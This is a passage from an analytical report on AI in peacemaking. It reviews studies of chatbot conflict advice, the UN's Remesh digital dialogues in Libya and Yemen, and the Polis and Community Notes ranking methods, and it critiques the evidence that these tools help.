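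Atalan and colleagues recommend training and operating rules for mediators, partnerships to help them adopt AI securely, and tests designed specifically for mediation. They also propose starting with a narrow pilot of a scenario simulation tool. This choice is surprising because simulation has less public evidence behind it than document sorting, which saved the Yemen team time. A narrow tool would at least be easier to check than a model of 15 million people. The workshop is good evidence of what practitioners want and fear, but it did not measure whether any tool helps them.

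### Advice from general chatbots

Many people in conflict zones have no specialised software and ask an ordinary chatbot. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which advises on negotiations and political transitions, has tested the advice they might get. In its first study, *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025), IFIT asked six chatbots about three situations from its own work in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. It used versions that were free at the time: ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek v3 and Mistral's Le Chat (IFIT, *AI on the Frontline* dataset, 2025).

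Each chatbot answered each question once, producing 18 answers. Two teams of five IFIT researchers scored the answers on ten standards, such as checking the user's goals or warning of risks, without knowing which chatbot had written which. For each standard, a "strong yes" earned 10 points, a "yes" 5, a "no" 0 and a "strong no" minus 5. Totals could range from −50 to 100. An answer with a "yes" on every standard would score 50, which IFIT treats as a pass.

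The chatbots' average score was about 27 out of 100. They did worst on basic due diligence, as they hardly ever asked about the situation or what the user wanted to achieve. They averaged 0.18 out of 10 for asking about context and 0.06 for asking about goals, compared with an average of about 3.3 out of 10 on the other eight standards.

IFIT soon tested whether added instructions would improve the chatbots' advice. For *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025), researchers gave the same chatbots the Syria and Mexico questions again, preceded by a paragraph telling them to follow basic practices of conflict resolution. *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 17.3 points. ChatGPT and DeepSeek passed, while the other four gained only about 10 points on average. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved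 but is Still Failing* (2026) gives the results of repeating the original test a year later, without the added paragraph, on the current versions of the six chatbots.

| Chatbot | July 2025 | August 2025, with added instructions | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 59.7 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | below 50 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | below 50 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 50.3 | 31.6 |
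| Gemini | 37.8 | below 50 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | below 50 | 30.2 |
| Average | about 27 | about 44 | 37.1 |

On these figures, one paragraph of instructions raised the average score more than a year of new models did. ChatGPT scored higher with the paragraph in 2025 than its successor did without it in 2026. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the instructions, because IFIT took them from its own scoring standards, so they told the chatbots what the examiners would look for. IFIT also compared results on two questions with earlier results on three, and leaving out Sudan could have changed the average by itself. Still, the score for asking about context rose from 0.18 to 4.65 in the retest, which suggests that a chatbot's failure to ask questions is largely a default behaviour that users or companies can change.

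A strength of the first study is that two teams scored the answers without knowing which chatbot they were judging. Its main weakness is the small number of answers. IFIT recorded only one per question, although a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If a chatbot's score is the average of its three answers, changing a single rating from "no" to "yes" moves the score by 1.7 points. Gemini's 7-point fall between 2025 and 2026 amounts to about four such changes out of 30 ratings, so it could easily be chance. The rise in the overall average is more convincing because five of the six chatbots improved.

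IFIT also set the standards itself. Its test ends after one answer, which penalises a chatbot that gives a first draft and would refine it in conversation, though it's reasonable to expect an adviser to ask about a situation before recommending anything. IFIT did not ask human mediators to answer the same questions, so nobody knows how an experienced mediator or an untrained local organiser would score. For someone who can't reach a mediator, the comparison with an untrained organiser may matter more.

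Another study, *Robots in the Middle* by Tan and colleagues, did compare a model with people, using 50 dispute scenarios. According to slides published by UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's commission on trade law, GPT-4o matched or beat people at choosing how to intervene in 62% of cases, and at writing the message in 84%. The people were annotators with varying legal knowledge, and none were mediators. The result shows that an older model could write a helpful message as well as people without mediation training, which is compatible with IFIT's low marks for advice about wars.

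Both studies grade what a chatbot wrote, and neither follows what happened to anyone who acted on it. The grades may not reflect the harm done, since a user may ignore bad advice, and an answer that meets every criterion could still send someone to meet the wrong commander. IFIT recommends asking several chatbots and comparing their answers. This can expose an eccentric suggestion, but it would not have helped with the main fault in 2025, which was that all six chatbots asked the user almost no questions.

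### Knowing when to step in

A mediator also has to decide when to speak. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CC-MEDIATION*, tested this with 1,661 artificial conversations between people from different countries. GPT-4o-mini played both speakers, who were instructed at a randomly chosen point to clash over a value. In one, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore argue about what makes a good neighbour.

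Six models read ten-turn conversations and were asked to name the turn at which a mediator should intervene. The right answer was always a turn from the third to the eighth, so a random guess within that range would be right 16.7% of the time. The models were right between 11.3% and 35.8% of the time. Five of them usually chose a turn before the quarrel had begun, and the turns they picked contained fewer signs of conflict than the rest of the conversation. Telling the models to reason step by step made five of the six less accurate.

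The researchers then told the models when to intervene and measured the effect of their messages. After the mediator's message, GPT-4o-mini continued the conversation, and a language model judged the speaker's stage at each turn on a six-stage scale, from failing to notice cultural differences (0) to being comfortable in more than one culture (5). The score is the speaker's average progress over the rest of the conversation. A speaker who moved at once from stage 1, treating the difference as a threat, to stage 3, accepting it as equally valid, and stayed there would score about 2.

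The models scored between 0.68 and 1.44 without guidance, and between 0.74 and 1.54 when the prompt explained which approach suits each stage. The reference messages, which GPT-4o-mini wrote with such guidance, averaged 1.64. The three strongest models came fairly close to the reference, so timing was the more serious problem, although Lee and colleagues describe the models' results as a failure.

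Lee and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three of the models. Before a model began to write, they could read the speaker's stage from this activity about 95% of the time, even when the model had been given no guidance. By the end of the message, this had fallen to 83% in the model's final layer. They conclude that the models recognised the speaker's stage but did not retain it while writing. IFIT's retest is consistent with this, since those models could also do more than they did unprompted.

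Training on 1,503 of the conversations raised the timing accuracy of three small models to between 92% and 98%. But the same program had produced both the training and the test conversations, so the models may partly have learned how GPT-4o-mini writes the start of an argument. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their low scores are weak evidence about current models. The speakers were also simulated. Lee and colleagues note that even a real person who sounds more accepting may only be saving face or avoiding a quarrel, and people at war have far more to disagree about than neighbours do.

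### The language of the question

The two sides in a conflict often speak different languages, and a chatbot may give them different answers to the same question. In 2024 Steinert and Kazenwadel reported that GPT-3.5 gave casualty figures for Israeli airstrikes that were about 34% lower when they asked in Hebrew than when they asked in Arabic. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the gap may be a different size in current models.

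The finding still matters for any attempt to give both sides a shared analysis. If each side asks a chatbot the same questions in its own language and gets different numbers, the software will widen the disagreement, and each side will have a seemingly neutral source for its own version.

These tools can also work better in one language than in another. Shawn Guttman, who founded Didi, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in 2024 that language models worked better in Hebrew than in Arabic, and that his company had been able to gather less material from Palestinian media. A tool with this weakness will analyse one side better than the other even if its designers favour neither. Translating everything into English, as the Yemen project did, lets the tool analyse all parties in the same language but adds translation errors. The conversations in CC-Mediation were originally in English,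 and Lee and colleagues warn that this leaves out a real difficulty of mediation, the advantage of the more fluent party. A mediator who plans to rely on a chatbot can at least ask it the same question in each side's language and compare the answers before showing them to anyone.

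## Mass online consultations in peace processes

A mediator with good analysis may still not know what the public would accept. Since 2020 the United Nations has tried to find out through digital dialogues, which are online consultations where many people answer open questions, vote on each other's answers and see the results. The best-known used Remesh, a commercial platform based in New York. The dialogues gave mediators quick answers from hundreds of people at a time. The main fighting in Libya's civil war had already stopped months before the first dialogue there. The two sides signed a ceasefire one week after that dialogue, and at least one news report links the two events.

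### How a dialogue on Remesh works

Organisers first decide whom to invite, and this choice largely determines what they can conclude from the results. An open call attracts whoever hears of the event and can get online, while an invitation list favours people the organisers already know. Wählisch and Kufus (2025), in *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, write that the UN first studied whom it could reach online in each country. Wählisch and Kufus have both worked on such dialogues, for the UN or for CMI, a Finnish peace foundation.

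Participants join through a link and enter general details such as age and gender. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe what happens next. (Konya works for Remesh.) Each open question goes through the same cycle:

1. The moderator sends the question, for example what will happen if the peace talks fail.
2. Each participant types an answer.
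3. The platform shows each participant a small sample of other people's answers. Participants say whether they agree with some of them, and for others choose which of two they prefer.
4. A program estimates how everyone would have voted on the answers they did not see. It then calculates what share of all participants, and of each subgroup, agrees with each answer.
5. Participants see how many people agreed with them, along with a selection of other answers. The moderator sees the full results and can change the next question.

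A cycle takes a few minutes, and a dialogue of about ten questions lasts between 15 minutes and an hour. People can also take part at different times. In that case, according to *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), they vote on earlier participants' answers but do not see how many others agreed with their own.

In these consultations, if most people reply that failed talks will lead to war, the moderator can immediately ask who they think would start it. An ordinary survey fixes its questions in advance, and often the possible answers too.

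### Filling in the missing votes

If 1,000 people each write one answer and can vote on every answer, there are a million possible votes. Each person can cast about ten votes in a few minutes, which gives 10,000 votes, or 1% of the total. A technique called matrix completion estimates the other 99%. An invented example with four people shows how it works.

| | Foreign fighters must leave | Hold elections this year | Disarm the militias first | Audit the central bank |
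|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amal | agree | agree | disagree | ? |
| Basim | agree | ? | disagree | agree |
| Dalia | disagree | disagree | agree | ? |
| Faris | disagree | ? | agree | disagree |

Amal and Basim voted the same way on the two answers they both saw. The program therefore predicts that Basim, like Amal, wants elections and that Amal, like Basim, wants the audit. By the same reasoning, it predicts that Faris opposes elections and Dalia opposes the audit.

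With a thousand people, the program looks for a few underlying patterns that account for most of the votes. It can do this by giving each person and each answer a short list of numbers, then adjusting the numbers until multiplying a person's list by an answer's list reproduces the known votes as closely as possible. The same multiplication then estimates the missing votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the newer method Remesh developed also uses a language model's representation of each answer, so answers with similar meanings start out with similar numbers.

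Staff from Remesh and the UN tested an early version on 110 online workers, who answered questions about their free time, politics and jobs. *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Masood and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants produced an average of 136 answers, 1,537 agreement votes and 1,453 choices between pairs per question in four minutes. With about 15 votes or choices per person, the model correctly predicted 70–80% of the votes hidden from it. By the model's own estimate, its figures for the share of people agreeing with an answer were uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points.

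A model can predict a quarter of the individual votes incorrectly and still estimate the total well, because wrong predictions of "agree" and "disagree" partly cancel out. But if the model misrepresents a whole group's views, its errors about that group will mostly go in the same direction, so few will cancel out. A margin of error calculated from the model's own assumptions will not reflect this bias.

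Suppose 850 men and 150 women take part, and each answer gets ten votes, of which one or two come from women. On one proposal, 80% of the men agree but only 30% of the women, so 72.5% of all participants agree. If the program assumes that the women think like the men, it will report 80% agreement for both groups. This overstates overall agreement by 7.5 points and women's agreement by 50. A mediator could then present the proposal to the negotiators as common ground even though most women oppose it.

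Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, looked for errors of this kind in 14 past consultations. None of them works for Remesh, but one works for Make.org, another consultation platform. The researchers hid 15% of the votes and tested how well several methods, including a version of Remesh's, predicted them. In the three consultations with data on participants' age, gender and politics, they recorded, for each answer, the error for the group the method got most wrong. These errors averaged 21.7 percentage points even with the best method. A method's accuracy in predicting single votes was a poor indicator of how badly it distorted the groups' views.

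The Remesh method offered the best balance of accuracy and low distortion, but Lequeu and colleagues consider none of the methods good enough for democratic use. The 21.7-point figure probably overstates the error in a complete dialogue, partly because the researchers left out the pair choices that Remesh collects. In addition, two of the three consultations came from Remesh and had only about six votes per answer, of which about one was hidden, so chance alone would produce some very large errors. Having so few votes per answer is still a problem, because one or two real votes are not enough to check an estimate for a small group. None of the 14 consultations was part of a peace process.

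One remedy is to ask everyone to vote on a short list at the end, as Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders did in a Remesh process in 2024. A final vote does not help if the organisers chose the wrong groups to compare. Remesh compares groups that the organisers define in advance, so a breakdown by age and gender will not show a split between supporters of rival militias.

### The first dialogues in Yemen and Libya

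The office of the UN envoy for Yemen held the first dialogue in June 2020. According to *AI & PEACEMAKING*, an online document that appears to be a UN description of the dialogue, more than 500 people took part, a third of them women, and the dialogue was held in Yemeni Arabic. Wählisch and Kufus write that the participants represented civil society and discussed a nationwide ceasefire, the political process and humanitarian needs. They add that the answers informed the UN's mediation strategy, but give no example of a decision that changed as a result.

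The Libyan dialogues are better documented. On 16 October 2020 UNSMIL, the UN mission in Libya, held a two-hour dialogue with about 1,000 Libyans aged 18 to 30 on security, the economy and politics. Its acting head at the time was Stephanie Williams, an American diplomat. The vast majority of participants agreed there was no military solution and called for an end to foreign intervention. They overwhelmingly supported an international audit of the central bank, and most wanted elections as soon as possible. When asked what would happen if all current efforts failed, they most often answered "war".

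The mission wanted these views for a series of meetings with young people that began two days later. According to UNSMIL (2020), on 26 October members of the Libyan Political Dialogue Forum heard recommendations from consultations with women, youth groups and mayors. The UN had convened the forum to agree on an interim government and elections. The public's views could therefore reach the political delegates, although the digital dialogue was only one of several consultations that conveyed them.

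Williams ran another dialogue with 1,000 people in January 2021, just after a committee of the forum had met in Geneva. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) reports that over 70% thought the committee's results were positive. It also reports that 76% supported elections on 24 December 2021 and 69% wanted a unified interim government until then. Prices were a major worry, and 46% said the economy had continued to get worse over the past year.

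The forum had chosen that election date earlier, in November, so the dialogue tested support for a plan the delegates had already made. Such a test is useful to a mediator trying to hold them to the plan. Wählisch and Kufus write that Williams took the findings back to the negotiating parties and reported them to the UN Security Council.

In the interview *Stephanie Williams, former Special Adviser to the United Nations Secretary-General for Libya* (Costa, 2025), Williams describes five online consultation sessions held over five months, mainly with young people. She presents them as a way to counter false stories on social media, such as the claim that only the Muslim Brotherhood wanted elections. The sessions trended online. According to an introduction to the same collection, ICIP's *Peace in the Digital Age* (2025), they helped push politicians to acknowledge public opinion.

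Williams also says the sessions showed that the vast majority of Libyans wanted elections. The dialogues cannot measure national opinion that precisely. A random sample of 1,000 people would usually come within about three percentage points of the national figure, but these participants chose to take part, and in the October session they were all under 31. The UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs acknowledges in its award entry, *AI for Peacebuilding*, that women made up no more than 15% of participants in any of the five dialogues. The team had to analyze the answers from women and ethnic minorities separately, a sensible precaution because a program may estimate their votes poorly.

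UNSMIL reported that every participant in the January dialogue supported the ceasefire. If that is literally true, either the dialogue included few people who wanted to keep fighting, or those people did not feel free to say so. Negotiators can use a dialogue like this to gauge support for a peace deal among people already willing to discuss one, but they learn much less about the people who might wreck the deal.

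### The dialogues since then

Konya and colleagues report that the UN had run more than 60 dialogues on Remesh by early 2025. They list Iraq, Lebanon, Haiti, Bolivia and Bahrain among the locations, but give no participant numbers or results for these. The dialogues supported official talks, unofficial talks or the work of local UN offices.

The UN still offers the service. UN DPPA describes it as a way for senior officials to consult up to 1,000 people at once in their own languages and dialects, on subjects including ceasefires and humanitarian measures. DPPA says anonymity particularly helps women, but cites no evaluation. The number of dialogues and countries has grown, but the limit is still 1,000 participants per session, although the award entry had predicted that it would rise to 10,000 within the year.

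The UN has also turned to Facebook in Libya. UNSMIL's *Youth in the Structured Dialogue plan to expand engagement via digital platform* describes a group for Libyans aged 18 to 35, with discussions, polls and live meetings. Young delegates in a newer round of political talks hope to use the poll results to strengthen their arguments. The group is technically simpler than matrix completion, but if it stays open, its members can return to a question as the talks develop.

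CMI held digital dialogues in Sudan in 2023, first with women's groups and networks and then with young people and the Resistance Committees, the neighbourhood groups behind many of Sudan's pro-democracy protests. Wählisch and Kufus explain whom CMI invited but do not report the results.

For its Yemen consultations in 2024 and 2025, CMI replaced the live event with a WhatsApp chatbot. CMI's *Amplifying youth voices in conflict zones* (2025) describes the round held between January and March 2025. The chatbot asked seven questions, and people could reply with voice messages in Yemeni Arabic. OpenAI software transcribed and translated the recordings. Another program, Talk to the City, then used a language model to sort the answers into themes, such as visions of Yemen's political future and the obstacles to achieving them.

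This method lets people explain themselves at length and avoids estimating missing votes, but the language model's summary can introduce errors. The respondents came from 18 governorates and eight political parties or groupings, and 36.8% were women. They completed 94.5% of the questions. That is a good result for participation, the lowest rung of the outcome ladder, and suggests that voice messages suited the people CMI reached. But CMI does not give the total number of respondents, so readers cannot tell how widely it consulted. It says the results gave mediators useful information but does not say what any mediator did with it.

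### Did the dialogues help to stop the fighting?

Bilich and colleagues estimated that ending one major conflict a week sooner could save 230 lives and $380 million. They calculated the number of lives by dividing an assumed 600,000 direct and indirect deaths a year by 49 conflicts, and then by 52 weeks. This is the average weekly death toll per conflict, and it is not evidence about whether a dialogue shortens a war.

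Libya is the case in which a dialogue and a ceasefire came closest together in time. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya et al., 2023) cites the use of Remesh there as an example of participants' votes influencing efforts to resolve a conflict, but does not say what the votes changed. The news outlet EnterpriseAM reports that a Libyan channel broadcast the discussions live and that the responses went to the ceasefire negotiations as public opinion. The connection between the dialogue and the ceasefire looks much weaker on a longer timeline.

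| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The forces of General Khalifa Haftar, who controls eastern Libya, attack Tripoli |
| January 2020 | Foreign governments meet in Berlin and back a ceasefire and talks |
| June 2020 | Haftar's forces retreat from western Libya after Turkey intervenes for the Tripoli government |
| 21 August 2020 | Political leaders on both sides call for a ceasefire |
| 10 October 2020 | The UN announces that political and military talks are resuming |
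| 16 October 2020 | About 1,000 young Libyans join the first digital dialogue |
| 23 October 2020 | Military delegates from both sides sign the ceasefire in Geneva |

The military balance explains most of this. Turkish drones and advisers had ended Haftar's hopes of taking Tripoli. If the Tripoli government's forces advanced east, they would face Russian mercenaries and aircraft and risk a war with Egypt, which had threatened to intervene. Each side now had reason to think it could not win without unacceptable losses, which in Fearon's theory makes a deal possible.

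Diplomacy turned the stalemate into an agreement. The Berlin conference had brought the sides' foreign backers into one process, and a joint commission of five officers from each side negotiated the military terms. Six days before the dialogue, UNSMIL (2020) announced the resumption of the talks. The week of the dialogue, the Russian foreign minister said after meeting his Italian counterpart that there was no alternative to a political solution, according to Libya Security Monitor's *14–20 October* (2020).

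The dialogue may have strengthened delegates who already wanted to sign, or made walking out more embarrassing. It could not guarantee anyone's safety or send foreign troops home. The ceasefire gave foreign fighters three months to leave. Less than a week before that deadline, most participants in the January dialogue called for them to go, but many of the fighters stayed. In her interview with Costa, Williams says she mediated the ceasefire, but she discusses the dialogues in connection with disinformation and the political talks, and does not credit them with ending the fighting.

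The timing is also misleading. The UN consulted young people in mid-October because negotiations were about to restart, and those negotiations led to the ceasefire. A dialogue prompted by talks will often come shortly before an agreement, even if it contributes nothing. This selection problem affects studies of mediation generally.

In Yemen, even the timing gives little reason to think that the dialogues led to the truce. The truce began on 2 April 2022, about 22 months after the first dialogue, and the war had escalated in between. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls the capital, launched a new offensive towards the oil-producing area of Marib in early 2021. In January 2022, forces backed by the United Arab Emirates drove them back in neighbouring Shabwa. The Houthis then fired missiles and drones at Abu Dhabi, and in March they hit an oil depot in the Saudi city of Jeddah. Saudi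 Arabia wanted a way out of an expensive war, and the Houthis had failed to take Marib.

The UN envoy's truce offered each side something useful. Cross-border attacks stopped, fuel ships could enter Hodeidah port, and commercial flights resumed from the capital, Sanaa. The 2020 dialogue covered both a ceasefire and humanitarian needs, so it may have helped the envoy's staff judge which measures would be popular. But Wählisch and Kufus do not link any of the truce's terms to the dialogue.

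Both agreements reduced the violence, but neither settled the conflict. The front between eastern and western Libya stayed mostly quiet, while fighting between armed groups in Tripoli killed dozens of people in August 2022 and again in August 2023. The December 2021 elections never took place. Although 76% of participants had supported that date, this support was not enough to overcome the politicians who benefit from delay. In October 2026, according to UN DPPA's *This Week in DPPA* (2026), the UN was still trying to win support for an agreement to hold the elections within two years, which one of Libya's main political bodies had rejected.

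Yemen's truce formally lapsed in October 2022, but full-scale war did not immediately resume. From late 2023 the Houthis attacked ships in the Red Sea, and the United States, Britain and Israel bombed targets in Yemen. In Sudan, where CMI consulted women and young people in 2023, the UN reported in October 2026 that the war was still intensifying. Blaming the dialogues for this violence would be as unfair as crediting them with the ceasefires, because the people who ordered the attacks had not taken part and did not have to listen to those who had.

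### Critics and organisers

Nearly everything known about these dialogues comes from the UN, CMI or Remesh. One exception is Altiok's study *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking*, presented in April 2023, which draws on interviews with people who took part in Libya and Yemen. Altiok, a doctoral student at the University of Notre Dame who had earlier done research for the UN, calls the evidence for the tools' benefits thin. The study's preliminary findings are that the dialogues worsened the effects of unequal internet access, created new privacy risks and broke the principle that peace work should do no harm. Altiok also argues that they reproduce colonial relationships, with technology and priorities coming from the global North.

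The summary of the study does not give the number of interviews or describe a specific case of harm, so it is better evidence of what worried participants than of how often people were harmed. The objection about power has a clear basis, because foreign officials choose the questions, a New York company estimates the votes, and the UN decides which results reach the negotiators.

Wählisch and Kufus acknowledge many of these risks and describe what organisers do about them. Organisers prefer text and voice, which use less bandwidth than video and help keep participants anonymous. CMI has worked with a technology company on a way to send participants mobile credit. The UN helped build a collection of Yemeni, Sudanese, Iraqi and Libyan Arabic so that software would handle those dialects better. Organisers collect only general details about participants and do not store phone numbers or IP addresses.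 These precautions are reasonable, although a voice message can identify the speaker even without a phone number.

The two also question the promise of speed in the title of Bilich and colleagues' study. Like Dialogue Action, they warn against trying to build trust faster. They see AI as more useful for analysing what people say and for hearing from those who are not in the room. This more modest claim fits the Libyan record better.

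They also acknowledge that showing an effect on decisions is one of the main difficulties, and that leaders can use a consultation as a substitute for change. A mission could address part of this problem at little cost. Before a dialogue, it could ask delegates privately what they think the public would accept and which proposals they would support, then ask again after showing them the results. It could also show the results to a randomly chosen half of the delegates a week before the others, and compare the two groups. With a few dozen delegates, such a test would detect only large effects, and delegates in the two groups would talk to each other. But it would begin to show whether delegates change their positions when they learn what the public thinks.

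## Polis and the search for statements that opposing groups share

Polis, an open-source web application first developed in 2012, groups participants by how they vote on statements, then looks for statements that all the groups support. On Remesh, organisers decide in advance which groups to compare. Taiwan used Polis to consult the public on regulating Uber, and Sudanese civilians have used it to discuss how to end their war. People who otherwise disagree do find statements on Polis that they can all endorse, but nobody has shown that this reduced violence anywhere.

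### From votes to an opinion map

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), all members of the organisations that develop the software, describe the method in *Polis*. An organiser posts an open question and usually adds a few "seed" statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to others', which makes it harder to start a quarrel or take the discussion off topic. Moderators can remove statements, or approve each one before it appears.

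Polis randomly picks the next statement a participant sees, but gives some statements better odds. Other things being equal, a statement with no votes is about 20 times as likely to appear as one with 15. The odds also rise if a statement divides people sharply or if many people agree with it. A statement with 80% agreement is 16 times as likely to appear as an otherwise similar one with 20%. Polis measures agreement across all participants, so a small group's favourite statement may get few votes because the larger group dislikes it. The extra weight for divisive statements counteracts this, but may not make up for it.

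The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An "agree" counts as 1, a "disagree" as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty, and Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement, a much cruder method than Remesh's. It also drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

Polis uses principal component analysis to draw a map from this table. The program gives every statement a weight, choosing the weights that spread people out as widely as possible, and the sum of a person's weighted votes is their position along one axis. The other axis shows the next most important pattern of disagreement that is unrelated to the first. The University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* explains that neither axis stands for any particular statement. People who have voted little would land near the centre, because most of their row consists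 of averages, so the program moves them outwards. Someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as the raw calculation would put them.

The last step is clustering. The program places a few centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It tries two to five groups and keeps the number that produces the tightest and best separated groups. Participants can see the resulting opinion map while they vote if the organisers allow it. Polis analyses only the votes, not the text of the statements, so it works equally well in any language.

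### Scoring agreement across groups

Ranking statements by total votes lets a large group outvote a small one. Bridging-based ranking instead orders statements by how well they are received across opposing groups. Polis does this by estimating the rate of agreement within each group and multiplying the rates together:

score = product over all groups of (1 + agreements) / (2 + votes)

Passes count as votes here. The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing an extreme result. For example, if only one person in a group has voted, and that person agreed, the group gets 2/3 instead of 1.

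Suppose the map shows a group A with 100 voters and a group B with 20, and everyone votes on two proposals.

| Proposal | Agree in A | Agree in B | Total | Polis score | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let aid convoys through | 80 | 15 | 95 | 0.58 | 75% |
| Give A's region its own army | 95 | 4 | 99 | 0.21 | 20% |

The regional army wins on total votes, but the aid convoys have a higher Polis score, at 81/102 × 16/22 (about 0.58) against 96/102 × 5/22 (about 0.21). The convoys also rank first on max-min agreement, which is the agreement rate in the group that likes a proposal least.

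The two measures can also rank proposals differently. If everyone in one group and half of the other accept a proposal, the product is about 0.50. If 70% of each group accept it, the product is 0.49. Polis would score these almost equally, but max-min agreement is 50% in the first case and 70% in the second. For a peace proposal, agreement in the less supportive group matters more, since the half that refuses may include people who can wreck the deal. Polis scores from different consultations are also hard to compare, because the product shrinks as groups are added. Agreement of 80% in every group gives 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five.

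Neither measure records how much people care. A participant who mildly approves of aid convoys and one whose family is starving each cast one vote. Small and colleagues plan to let people mark a statement as important to them. A statement can also score highly just because it is vague.

### Estimating support without sorting people into groups

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, ranks across a divide without splitting people into groups. Users write notes that correct or explain misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version, from when X was still Twitter and employed all of them. The program predicts each rating, where 1 is helpful and 0 is not, with the equation

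rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i<sub>u</sub> is how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f<sub>u</sub> and the note's slant is f<sub>n</sub>, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The note's appeal after allowing for everyone's viewpoint is i<sub>n</sub>. The program estimates all these numbers together, choosing those that best reproduce the actual ratings, without anyone labelling the raters as left or right. It also penalises large values, five times as heavily for μ, i<sub>u</sub> and i<sub>n</sub> as for f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub>, so it gives a note a high i<sub>n</sub> only when viewpoint cannot explain the ratings. Twitter showed a note to the public if its i<sub>n</sub> was at least 0.40.

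An invented example without the penalties shows the effect. Let μ and leniency add up to 0.3 for everyone, and let viewpoint be 1 for left-leaning raters and −1 for right-leaning ones. Nine left-leaning raters call a note helpful (1), and the only right-leaning rater does not (0). A slant of 0.5 and an appeal of 0.2 reproduce these ratings (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1, and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0). Because its appeal is so low, the note stays hidden even though 90% of its raters found it helpful. Four out of five raters on each side call another note helpful. Its slant is 0 and its appeal is 0.5, so the public sees it with only 80% approval.

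Wojcik and colleagues have better evidence for Twitter's notes than anyone has for Polis. In randomised experiments, people who saw the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than people who saw none. The experiments show that the notes had an effect, but not whether the ranking method contributed to it. A survey in December 2021 provides better evidence on the ranking method, because it compared notes chosen by this kind of model with notes chosen by an older rule that required 84% of raters to find a note helpful. The model's notes made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for the older rule's notes. Republicans' ratings of the notes improved more than Democrats' did.

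The model would need changes before anyone used it in a war. It places all raters on a single line. Adding a second dimension hardly improved its predictions, but its raters were all in the United States, where most political disputes follow one divide. Sudan is divided by region, ethnicity and the role of religion as well as by the two armies. The model also excludes raters whose judgements match the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time. This and other filters removed about half of the raters. The 66% cutoff is a reasonable defence against careless or malicious rating, but a mediator needs to hear from people who keep rejecting the emerging consensus.

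### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis was in vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteer programmers set up after student protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament in 2014. In 2015 its organisers used Polis to ask how Taiwan should deal with Uber. They invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertised on Facebook to reach men and women in different parts of the country.

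Nearly 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. Moderators removed those that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, leaving 98. Polis then excluded everyone who had cast fewer than seven votes, more than a third of the participants, which left 1,238 people in the analysis. In a consultation where internet connections are poor, the same rule would exclude many of the people whom organisers find hardest to reach.

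The participants split into a group for Uber and a group against it. The axis that separated them accounted for 22% of the variation in votes, and the map's other axis for 6.2%. The map therefore showed the main dispute fairly well but left out more than 70% of the variation.

Both groups wanted safe rides, fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance for drivers. Wording made a large difference to what they accepted. Opponents of Uber rejected the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. One of the most popular statements was that the government should respond to Uber while also raising the standard of taxis, so that passengers got the same quality from both. Someone had stated the complaint without insulting the drivers, in wording that a survey with fixed questions would probably have missed.

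Taiwan's government used the results of vTaiwan's discussion of Uber when it drew up its rules, but the dispute continued. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 under threat of heavy fines, came back two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental firms, and faced new restrictions in 2019 after taxi drivers protested. *AI and the New Shape of Democratic Power and Peace Processes* (Jankin, Perdomo and colleagues, 2026) is therefore generous in listing Uber among the issues that vTaiwan successfully resolved.

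The government never had to follow vTaiwan's results. Volunteers have kept the project going, but much of Taiwan's official online consultation moved to Join, a government platform that adopted Polis. According to Small and colleagues, half of the country's citizens had joined it. Taiwan's experience is good evidence that Polis can find common ground in a bitter commercial dispute. But Taiwan was a peaceful democracy, where a ministry could turn a popular statement into a rule and fine anyone who broke it.

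### Sudan's Tagadom process

Peacebuilders have also tried Polis where no such authority exists. In Somalia, the peacebuilding organisation Build Up combined it with a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions in Somali and English about a survey of trust and safety. Jankin and colleagues say this made technical data accessible to local people, but they do not report whether it affected conflict. The largest known effort is in Sudan, where the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), went to war in April 2023.

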